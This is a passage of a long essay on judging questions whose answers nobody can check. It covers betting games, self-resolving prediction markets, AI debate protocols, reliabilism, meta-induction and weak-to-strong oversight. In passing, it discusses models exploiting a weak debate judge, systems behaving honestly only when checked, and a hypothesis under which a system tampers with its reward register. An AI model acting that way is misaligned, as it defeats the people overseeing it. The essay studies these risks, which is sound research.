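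The reader who planned to build a company also doubted that a correct metaphilosophy exists. Perhaps people just make things up based on their upbringing and surroundings, and there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Some methods could still be better than others for the problems we care about. Dai called this a definite possibility and wished more people would study it. Another participant thought the lack of a correct method would make the work more urgent, because we couldn't hope for more capable AI systems to find one. We would have to decide which ways of reasoning we endorse before handing the questions over to them.

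## The view that bets can be settled when nobody can check the answer

Nobody can look up whether the surgeon would be doing wrong, whichever ways of reasoning we endorse. Several researchers have tried to replace a judge who knows the truth with a procedure that relies only on checks somebody can make. They had mathematics, policy questions and the supervision of AI in mind, not ethics, and in each case someone or something still makes the final decision.

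### Turning a claim into a game

An observer could one day confirm "Bob will die" but could never refute it, so a share that pays $1 on his death works well. Since "Bob is immortal" can be refuted but never confirmed, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, use a share that pays $1 immediately and requires the holder to return the $1 if Bob dies.

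The twin prime conjecture, read as "for every number x there is a pair of twin primes above x", fits neither pattern, because finding one pair doesn't prove it and failing to find the next doesn't refute it. One could check the claim up to some limit and raise the limit every day, but this method can give the wrong answer at every limit. For example, the claim "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true among the numbers up to any limit, because the limit itself is the largest of them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that no computable rule for valuing shares approaches the right value for every claim, once claims can have four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is".

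They therefore adapt a game devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A verifier defends the claim and a falsifier attacks it. If the claim begins with "for every", the falsifier names a number, and if it begins with "there is", the verifier names one. The players continue until only a claim about particular numbers is left. A computer checks that claim, and the winner gets $1.

Suppose a trader pays 80 cents for a share in the twin prime conjecture, which entitles her to play as verifier. The share is an obligation, because she must accept whatever number the falsifier names. The falsifier names 1,000, so she now holds a share in "there is a pair of twin primes above 1,000". This new share is an option, because she may exchange it for a share in any instance she likes. She chooses 1,019, the computer confirms that 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime, and she collects $1. Players may also name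 several numbers at once, so an unsure verifier can offer "this pair or that pair". If she expects to win 80% of the time, the original share is worth 80 cents to her, even if nobody knows whether the conjecture is true.

### Truth, proof and winning

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want bets on truth instead of proof. They argue that a market that pays only when a proof arrives prices provability, though they acknowledge that logical induction partly avoids this by valuing shares in every plausible world. They also object that logical induction's prices don't reflect the connection between a general claim and its instances, that it is hard to extend beyond formal logic, and that it doesn't explain why we should trust the chosen axioms. They would like the explanation to be that formal theories make a lot of money on the market.

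In a logical inductor, the price of the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent settles below $1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to improve on this. In the game, the falsifier has to produce a contradiction. If shares in the claim work like shares in Bob's immortality, a trader can pay 90 cents, receive $1 at once and, if the axioms are consistent, never have to return it. They count only the cash a trader has, not what its shares would be worth in each plausible world, so this trader would exploit any market that kept the price at 90 cents.

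The paper's main theorem states that a claim's price approaches $1 if some program, playing as verifier, would beat every program playing as falsifier. Some true claims don't meet this condition, such as the claim that for every program there is a number of steps after which it has either stopped or will never stop. The falsifier names a program, the verifier names a number of steps, and the falsifier wins by showing that the program stops later than that. To always win, a verifier program would have to compute, for any given program, a number of steps by which it will have stopped if it ever stops. No program can do this, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the claim's price. A logical inductor's price for the claim still goes to $1, because the claim is easy to prove. The paper relates its notion of truth to constructivism, the view that proving that something exists requires showing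 how to find it.

The theorem also seems too strong, because players may pass while they calculate, and a falsifier who passes forever never lets the verifier collect. The earlier sentence S illustrates the problem. It states that for every whole number k, the price of S falls below 1/k dollars on infinitely many days. If S is true, a verifier can win by waiting for a suitable day and naming it, so by the theorem the price would approach $1, which makes S false. If S is false, a falsifier can win by naming the right k and a late enough day, so the price would approach zero, which makes S true. The guarantee therefore can't hold for every such sentence if a program computes the prices. Deadlines would prevent stalling, but a verifier who needed longer to find her number would then lose on a true claim.

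In this scheme the judge only has to rule on single instances, which reduces its work in mathematics. This helps less with "Bob committed the crime", because no future observation will reveal whether he did. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that such a claim still bears on things we can observe, such as whether office supplies go missing after you hire him, and they leave bets on it to future work. "Killing the patient is wrong" is harder still, because people don't agree that any observation bears on it.

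### Forecasters who score one another

Many policy questions have an answer that nobody will ever confirm, such as how many jobs a tax cut created. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring each forecaster against a later one who has more information. If a forecaster reports a probability of q and the later forecaster, called the reference, reports r, the score is

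r × log(q) + (1 − r) × log(1 − q)

with natural logarithms. Scores closer to zero are better. When the reference reports 0.8, a report of 0.8 scores −0.500 and a report of 0.5 scores −0.693. Nothing scores better than 0.8 in this case, so a forecaster who can't influence the reference should report whatever she expects the reference to say. The market pays her for improving on the previous forecast. If she moves it from 0.5 to 0.8, she earns 0.193 when the reference says 0.8 and loses 0.223 when the reference says 0.5.

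Paying people to agree with a peer usually gives them reasons to lie. If the peer can read a forecaster's report, the forecaster may exaggerate, because two people who agree on an extreme forecast score better than two who agree on a moderate one. For example, two reports of 0.95 score −0.199, while two reports of 0.8 score −0.500. If the peer can't read the report, the forecaster does better by moving it towards what everyone believed at the start.

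Srinivasan and colleagues show that both temptations fade when the reference has enough independent evidence that the forecaster lacks. If each forecaster gets a private hint that is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that after 21 further hints, the belief a forecaster expects the reference to reach is within one percentage point of her own. If the hints are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149 further hints.

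In the preferred design, forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The organiser then scores the earlier forecasts against the last one, except those made just before it, which earn a flat fee. To score about 100 people and leave the final 21 unscored, the organiser would set the closing probability at 1/121. Forecasters don't know whether they will be near the end, and each has an 84% chance of being scored.

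The proof that honesty pays needs several assumptions:

- Everyone is a perfect Bayesian who doesn't mind risk, and everyone knows this.
- They all start from the same prior.
- Each possible hint leads to a different belief, so that others can work out the hint from the forecast.
- The hints are independent once the truth is given.
- No hint is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying as long as the others are honest. Another equilibrium is for everyone to repeat the same number whatever they believe. Nobody then improves on anyone else's forecast, so all the scores are zero. Honest forecasters expect to earn more than that, which gives some protection against laziness. But they earn no more than forecasters who all swap the labels. If the first forecast is 50% and everyone reports the opposite probability, such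 as 20% when they mean 80%, the scores are exactly what honest reports would have earned, and the market's answer is backwards. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such equilibria less plausible.

The independence assumption seems the most likely to fail. If 50 forecasters have read the same mistaken article, each new report will look like independent evidence. The final forecaster will be confident and wrong, and the people who agreed with her will be paid well. Copies of one AI model would have the same problem. The assumption of a shared prior also fails in the surgeon's case, because people start from different moral views and don't treat each other's verdicts as evidence of a common fact.

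The last forecaster is in effect the judge. She doesn't know the answer, and the market depends on her to combine everyone's evidence honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues mention an alternative in which the organiser puts people he trusts in the final places, which makes this dependence explicit. They describe earlier tests of related schemes as few, with mixed results, and say that testing their own is the most important next step.

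### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human who could not have worked it out alone. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other picks one to attack, and they repeat this until the human can judge the remaining claim. As in the verification game, the judge sees only the last step.

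In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious weakness of debate, the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and find that it isn't, so they know at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither can find out which. The honest debater can only guess, and will usually pick a range that has no factor.

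*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the honest side has to do. A prover, Alice, still divides her claim into parts, but an estimator, Bob, gives each part a probability instead of attacking one. Alice then chooses a part and may bet that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part.

Bob acts like the market in logical induction, and Alice acts like a trader. If Bob's price for a claim is p, Alice can in effect buy or short one share at that price, or decline to trade. In the early rounds, Bob's own probabilities for the parts of the claim settle the bet, so Alice profits if those probabilities don't fit his price for the whole. A human settles the bet in the last round. The stakes grow each round so that if Bob lies early and then returns to the truth, he loses more on the later bet than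 he gained on the earlier ones.

Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't tell which way to bet. If she divides the chosen range into ten again, Bob is typically off by only about one percentage point, and he wins without finding the flaw.

The guarantee uses a number ρ that measures how fragile an argument is. If nobody can change the probability of any part by more than ε, the probability of the whole changes by at most ρ × ε. Suppose a claim holds if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn it, a sceptic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. With d levels of division, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

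honest Alice's expected payoff ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

on nearly all questions, provided that she knows the answers to the parts and her argument has a fragility of at most ρ. They also prove that for any Alice there is a Bob who can hold her to

average payoff ≤ (fraction of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. The 2025 version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

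These guarantees have limited practical use. When ρ is 4 and d is 5, honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096 of the final stake. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs him by correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way.

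### Arguments that depend on every step

A fragile argument loses even when it is correct, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid rewarding false ones. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plainer account by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. The protocol excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. Irving added that the debaters must be similar models, because a much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob.

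Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical parts of an argument to computer-checked proof and debating the rest. That seems sensible for science, where evidence often comes from many separate studies. But many philosophical arguments are more like proofs, with a few premises that all have to be true.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice says which of her supporting claims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise, he picks one of the claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice says 66 of 99 papers support her but most are really against her, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad, so a random choice finds a bad one about a quarter of the time. If she says 50 of 99 support her, one bad paper would overturn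 the result, and Bob can reject the argument without reading any of them.

If Alice's answer is wrong, a debate with d levels exposes the error with probability at least ρ^(−d). For a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, and 5,000 repetitions would have a more than 99% chance of exposing it. Checking every paper at every level would take about 9.5 billion checks. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier one is an average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the human judge questions and read the answers. To do substantially better, researchers would need to know something about how the judge reaches its verdicts.

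Both protocols define the correct answer through the human's verdicts on the smallest claims, so the theorems guarantee that the debate reaches the answer those verdicts imply. That answer is true only if the verdicts are. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account asked what happens if people are biased in a consistent direction, Irving agreed that this can break the scheme and called it a big issue. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan from the British government's AI Security Institute for arguing that an AI system is safe, also lists good human input as a requirement for debate. In the surgeon's case, a debate could show people what their judgements about smaller questions imply, but not that those judgements are right. The surgeon's opponents and defenders might still give different verdicts at the last step.

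### Debate in practice

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long reading passages, with larger models as the final judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Slightly larger models did little better. The prover often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the claim being argued, and in a sample debate the estimator answered close to 50% at every level. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the incentives the theory describes and what gradient-based training rewards, and they call the failure structural, not just a result of scale. But they also list small models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and shallow debates among the limitations that probably contributed, so the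 experiment can't separate the two explanations. They didn't get as far as testing obfuscated arguments. Their results do show that training may not reach an equilibrium that rewards honesty, even if one exists.

Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Compared with letting the first model defend its answer unopposed, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers, and the improvement mostly came from the judge accepting fewer wrong ones.

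The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two failed pairings, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony, and did less checking of its own than it did without a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing after the critic's first statement, which suggests that the judge gained more from a second opinion than from the debate.

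People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technical topics. The researchers had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who might be defending either answer, accuracy was about 50%. When the researchers combined several people's votes, weighting some more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

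AI judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also review experiments that use debate for training. In one, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method did.

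With two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Barnes argued in 2025 that experiments on debate should test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. By that standard, none of these judges is reliable enough yet to settle a bet that nobody else can check. The researchers could count the judges' mistakes only because they had chosen questions with known answers.

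## The view that a judge can earn trust on questions with known answers

Questions with known answers can also help us choose a judge for questions whose answers nobody can check. We could test different ways of forming beliefs on the known answers, and then rely on the ones that make the fewest mistakes. People already do something like this. If later discoveries have often proved a historian right, her colleagues will listen to her on a question that no discovery is likely to settle.

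### Goldman's reliabilism

The view descends from reliabilism, the standard that Thicke applies to markets. Alvin Goldman gave reliabilism its best-known form in 1979. He argued that seeing something in good light justifies a belief and wishful thinking doesn't, because of the two, only seeing usually leads to true beliefs. A person's eyes have to be reliable to justify her beliefs, but she doesn't have to be able to show that they are.

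Goldman set a different standard for reasoning, because even perfect logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions. He required only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually gives true conclusions when its premises are true. An AI system's record in mathematics and science can show that it meets this condition. But a verdict on the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five also depends on moral premises, which may be false even if the system reasons well from them.

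In 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman described a further difficulty, the generality problem. Every piece of reasoning belongs to many types of process. A system that condemns the surgeon is reasoning carefully and also reasoning about ethics, and the two types may have very different error rates. Suppose the system has answered 3,000 checkable questions without a mistake. If these were a random sample of its careful reasoning, we could be 95% confident that its error rate for such reasoning is below about 0.1%, but they were drawn only from questions that somebody could check.

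### What a record of success guarantees

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed a theory of how to use such records, called meta-induction. Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, traces it to Hans Reichenbach, who proposed in 1938 that we justify a method by comparing it with the alternatives rather than by proving that it must succeed.

The theory borrows its main result from machine learning. Suppose m methods each give a probability for every event in a series. A method's loss is the distance between its forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% loses 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. The meta-inductivist forecasts a weighted average of the methods' forecasts, giving each method the weight

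e^(−η × total loss so far)

where η determines how strongly the weights respond to losses. With a suitable η for a series of n events,

average loss ≤ average loss of the best method + √(ln m / (2n))

With ten methods, the last term is about 0.034 after 1,000 events and 0.0034 after 100,000. In the series of 1,000 events, a method whose total loss is 50 more than the leader's has less than 1/800 of the leader's weight.

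The result assumes nothing about the events. It holds even if an opponent chooses them after seeing the forecasts. The proof is similar to the one that bounds the mistakes Solomonoff's method can make. Bad combined forecasts shrink the total weight, but the total can never fall below the weight of the best method.

A meta-inductivist must be able to average the predictions of the methods it follows. Suppose one method always says yes, another always says no, and the meta-inductivist must also answer yes or no. An opponent who always picks the outcome opposite to the meta-inductivist's answer makes it wrong every time, although one of the two methods is right at least half the time. If the meta-inductivist may announce 50%, it loses only 0.5 per event. The ban on traders who jump from buying to selling protects a logical inductor in a similar way.

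The guarantee is relative to the available methods, so someone who combines ten worthless methods may do no better than the best of them. It also covers only questions whose answers we learn. If we learn the answers to the first 1,000 questions but never to the next 1,000, the weights stop changing after the first 1,000, and the theorem doesn't limit the mistakes on the rest. To keep relying on the leading method for those questions, we have to assume that its reliability carries over.

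### A contest between ways of reasoning

Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, that depends on this premise. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might favor intuitions about particular cases and another general principles, and they might weigh simplicity against fit to the data differently. The systems would compete on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and people would then ask the winners the questions that can't be checked.

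How much a contest on checkable questions helps us choose a judge for uncheckable ones depends on the correlation between the two skills. Suppose 100 systems enter, and their scores on both kinds of question follow bell curves. The winner will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on checkable questions. If the correlation is 0.8, we should expect it to be about 2 standard deviations above the mean on uncheckable questions, ahead of about 98% of the entrants. If the correlation is 0.2, the advantage falls to half a standard deviation, which is ahead of about 69%. If the correlation is zero, choosing the winner is no better than choosing an entrant at random. We can't estimate the correlation from the contest, because it measures only one of the two skills.

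Some differences between systems won't affect the contest. Suppose two entrants do science identically, but one believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong and the other that we should always save the most lives. Neither principle changes a proof or a weather forecast, so the two will tie however many questions they answer, but they will give opposite verdicts on the surgeon. We can learn more from the contest about habits that matter in both science and ethics, such as how readily a system gives up a simple theory when the evidence is against it.

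Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges much of this, including that the right way to reason about checkable matters may be wrong for others, and that good reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions. But Bentham's Bulldog responds that the training might also improve intuitions. For example, people neglect the size of a problem partly because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system might not have this weakness. Combining the views of several winners would also reduce the influence of any one constitution's peculiarities. These replies work best for errors with a known cause. They don't help us choose between the two moral principles, since neither seems to result from a failure to picture large numbers.

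Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if this plan fails, it is hard to see what could assure us that AI systems had reached the right answers. But we could supplement the contest by examining whether a winner's principles are plausible in themselves, or by adding philosophical questions whose answers we feel sure of, such as whether pointless agony is bad. Either addition would make our own philosophical judgement part of the test again.

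A contest also measures only how systems answer when somebody can check. A system could answer honestly in the contest and say whatever served its purposes elsewhere, and its score would not change. Carlsmith thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably be capable of good philosophy by default, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to use that ability as we would want. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Shulman himself said that society may need to do a lot of work to get better at testing claims that an AI system's advice is honest.

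### Letting each generation grade the next

In the other proposal, human philosophers would first grade AI systems on philosophical skill, and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. Once the systems surpassed most human philosophers, they would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this could work because people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher than to match his work.

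The graders would reward good reasoning whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. Developers could also run several such chains and put more trust in conclusions that all of them reached. Bentham's Bulldog again raises the main doubts. An ideal Kantian might reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian, in which case better reasoning would never lead them to agree. Above some level of ability, graders may also be unable to recognise work better than their own.

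Experiments with known answers can partly test whether a weaker grader can improve a stronger system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to disagree with those answers where it was confident, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. This was possible because GPT-4 had already learned a great deal that the weaker model hadn't, and the training brought out some of it. Part of the dispute is whether a model has also learned a comparable amount of correct philosophy that it doesn't express.

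A chain of graders is more fragile than a single step. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and used the results to estimate how chains of overseers would perform. They considered a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to score about 91%. They estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other games, which included finding planted flaws in code. The stronger systems in these games were trying to win, so the figures may be too pessimistic for a cooperative system.

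There is less evidence on how well AI systems grade philosophy itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This suggests that current models aren't ready to take over from the first human graders. It doesn't show how well the humans judged, since nobody has a list of correct scores independent of human opinion.

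Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog also rates current systems above most undergraduates in philosophy but somewhat below doctoral students.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

The essay's broader argument for carry-over is that humans already know things they can't verify. For example, we know that stars still exist after they leave the part of the universe we can see. One explanation Dai considered is that the ability to do philosophy evolved as a by-product of general intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this explanation and thinks the same might happen in AI systems, especially if developers aim for it.

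Extending trust from questions we can check to questions we can't is easiest to defend when a tested theory covers both, as it does for stars inside and outside the visible universe. We have tested physics on many objects that we can see, and our theories imply that the edge of the visible universe depends on where we stand, so there is no reason for a star to vanish there. No comparable theory connects success in physics with success in ethics.

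The argument from evolution has a different weakness. It assumes that humans have a good deal of philosophical knowledge, which is hard to establish without already knowing the answers. Bentham's Bulldog cites once-popular views that philosophers have largely abandoned, such as logical positivism, which held that a claim is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. That is a reasonable example of progress, but exposing a faulty theory may be easier than finding a correct one, especially when the theory seems to fail its own test, as logical positivism does.

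### Whether a method can vouch for itself

Sceptics object that every attempt to show a method reliable uses some method. Feldbacher-Escamilla presents this old difficulty, usually credited to Agrippa the Sceptic, as a conflict between four plausible claims:

- Some beliefs are justified.
- A belief is justified only if another justified belief supports it.
- Support never runs in a circle.
- Chains of support are finite.

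Suppose someone has only three beliefs, A, B and C. A rests on B, and B rests on C. C needs support too, but resting it on A or B would complete a circle. Adding more beliefs only postpones the problem, so at least one of the claims must be false. Reliabilists reject the second claim, because they think a reliable process can justify a belief without a further belief that the process is reliable.

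Meta-induction avoids the circularity of defending learning from experience by its past success, which assumes that past success is a guide to the future. The theorem about weighted averages needs only mathematics, so it gives us a reason to follow successful methods without making that assumption. Schurz then argues from their track record that we should learn from experience, because methods that do so have been more successful than their rivals.

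This leaves the question of whether a judge's reliability on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, a driver tests her fuel gauge using only the gauge itself. It shows a full tank, so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this on many days, she decides that the gauge is reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, because she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. To test it, she needs an independent measurement of the fuel, such as a dipstick reading, and nobody has an equivalent check for the surgeon's case.

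If we asked the winner of Shulman's contest whether its reliability extends to ethics, we couldn't check its answer, and its record doesn't show that it can answer such a question. A trustworthy system would say yes, but so would an overconfident one. A "no" would be more informative because it would count against trusting the system on ethics even if it were wrong, since the system would then have made a mistake about the kind of question we wanted it to answer.

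This is a version of the problem of the criterion, but some self-checks are still useful. An eye test can reveal that we need glasses even though we use our eyes to read the results. A system fails such a check if rewording a case changes its moral verdict. These checks can expose an unreliable judge, but passing them shows only that the judge is consistent.

### How far skill spreads

Researchers can at least measure whether skill in one field carries over to another whose answers they know. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models on tasks including mathematics, science questions, coding and planning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not gained much elsewhere. They then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning, which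 rewards correct answers, improved across fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Carry-over therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject. But these tests mostly have answers that a computer can score, so they don't show whether skill carries over to questions whose answers can't be checked.

Skill at one task can also fail to carry over to another in the same field. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best models scored 93% on graduate-level science questions in 2025, compared with 81.2% for human experts. On a test that required working through research papers to answer questions, the best system scored 38.8%, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. Models have improved since then, but someone who chose a research assistant by its score on the first test would have badly misjudged how well it would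 do on the second.

METR's work gives a longer record. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original paper, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but that models did much worse on less structured tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test, because a program can pass every test and still be unfit to use.

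In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. As part of a project that tests AI on long, messy work, they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

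Ten days later METR published a more encouraging account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reported that the abilities models need for AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though they were still weak at some of them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results clearly useful, as Newsroom America also reports.

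Models can improve on open-ended tasks while the gap between their performance on those and on checkable tasks widens. If they go from 40% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 20% on open-ended ones, the gap doubles. Internal data from AI companies fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that the difference is growing.

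It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from checkability. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites METR's suggestion that models may do well on one set of coding tasks because the tasks have precise, checkable specifications, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, even though people can test code. So some of the unevenness must have other causes.

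A wide gap also doesn't refute Shulman's proposal. The proposal depends on the ranking of systems carrying over, while the figures on gaps measure their level of performance. Students may all get lower marks in Latin than in mathematics, even if the best mathematicians are also the best at Latin. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in intelligence tests, where people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* replies that all these tests use questions with clear answers, so the pattern isn't evidence about vague questions such as how to live a good life. That is a fair objection to the evidence, but the essay also claims that the two abilities "have nothing to do with each other". This doesn't follow, because nobody has measured the correlation and it may not be zero.

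Newer models are better than older ones at both checkable and hard-to-score tasks, but this doesn't show that one skill helps the other, because newer models also have more training of almost every kind. A better test would take many systems of similar size and training that differ in their rules of reasoning, rank them on checkable questions, and have philosophers grade their arguments without knowing the ranking. This would show whether the top-ranked systems also reason in ways that philosophers respect, though not whether their conclusions are true.

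## How an AI system should weigh strong and weak evidence

Philosophers' grades would be weak evidence, so a developer who trained an AI system on them would have to decide how much to trust them when they conflict with the system's own reasoning. Demski thinks current training methods handle such conflicts badly. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics, and somewhat less well in programming, because the check on the final answer is much more reliable than the reasoning that led to it. On vaguer questions, the reasoning may be about as reliable as the check.

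Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand. An argument of a kind that is right 80% of the time supports yes, and a grader who is right 99% of the time says no. If their mistakes are independent, the odds of yes are 4/1 × 1/99, which makes yes about 4% likely, so it makes sense to train the system to answer no. If the grader is right only 60% of the time, the odds of yes are 4/1 × 2/3, which makes yes about 73% likely. Training that rewards agreement with the grader would still push the system towards no.

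### Arguments as fallible judgements

Demski wants training to treat each argument as a judgement, which is evidence about other claims and can be revised in light of them. In the example with the weak grader, the disagreement should lower our trust in both the argument and the grader. The argument's chance of being right falls from 80% to 73%, and the grader's from 60% to 27%. Over many such cases, a system could learn which kinds of argument tend to fail.

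In principle, an AI system could learn something about how reliable its evidence is without an answer key. Suppose three graders mark the same yes-or-no questions, make independent mistakes, and each pair agrees 68% of the time. Then each grader must be right either 80% or 20% of the time. The grades don't show which, so we need some other reason to think the graders are better than chance. Independence is also hard to get, especially between arguments from one model.

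Demski's proposal is far from being an algorithm. He doesn't specify what counts as a single argument, how a neural network would store its trust in each kind, or how a training step would divide credit among the arguments behind an answer. The published algorithm for logical induction is far too slow to fill these gaps.

### Complete feedback

In a related note, Demski asks which of a system's beliefs its trainer should be able to correct. He calls feedback complete if the trainer can insert any trader into the market. She can then push the price of any sentence, including one that no observation will settle. In the earlier example, two traders together ordered 3 − 4p shares, which gave a price of 75 cents. A trainer who thinks the right price is 40 cents can add a trader who orders k(0.4 − p) shares. The price falls to 57.5 cents if k is 4 and to about 41 cents if k is 96. She can also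 cancel a trader's influence by inserting a second trader that calculates the first one's orders and places the opposite ones.

With partial feedback, the trainer settles only some sentences, and the system forms its own views on the rest. In reinforcement learning, for example, the system receives rewards and observations and has to work out what the rewards are for. Suppose one hypothesis is that the trainer values helpful answers, and another is that only the number in the reward register matters. As long as helpful answers earn high rewards and the system can't tamper with the register, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly, so the system can't tell from the rewards which is right. If it later gets a chance to tamper, a system acting on the second hypothesis would take it, and the high reward that followed would confirm the hypothesis. With complete feedback, the trainer could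 bet against the sentence "a reward gained by tampering is good".

Demski concludes that partial feedback always fails to rule out some bad hypotheses. Rewarding accurate predictions doesn't avoid the problem, because a hypothesis could predict well and also use its predictions to influence people. The argument is convincing wherever a good and a bad hypothesis agree on everything the trainer can give feedback on, though it doesn't show how likely training is to produce the bad one.

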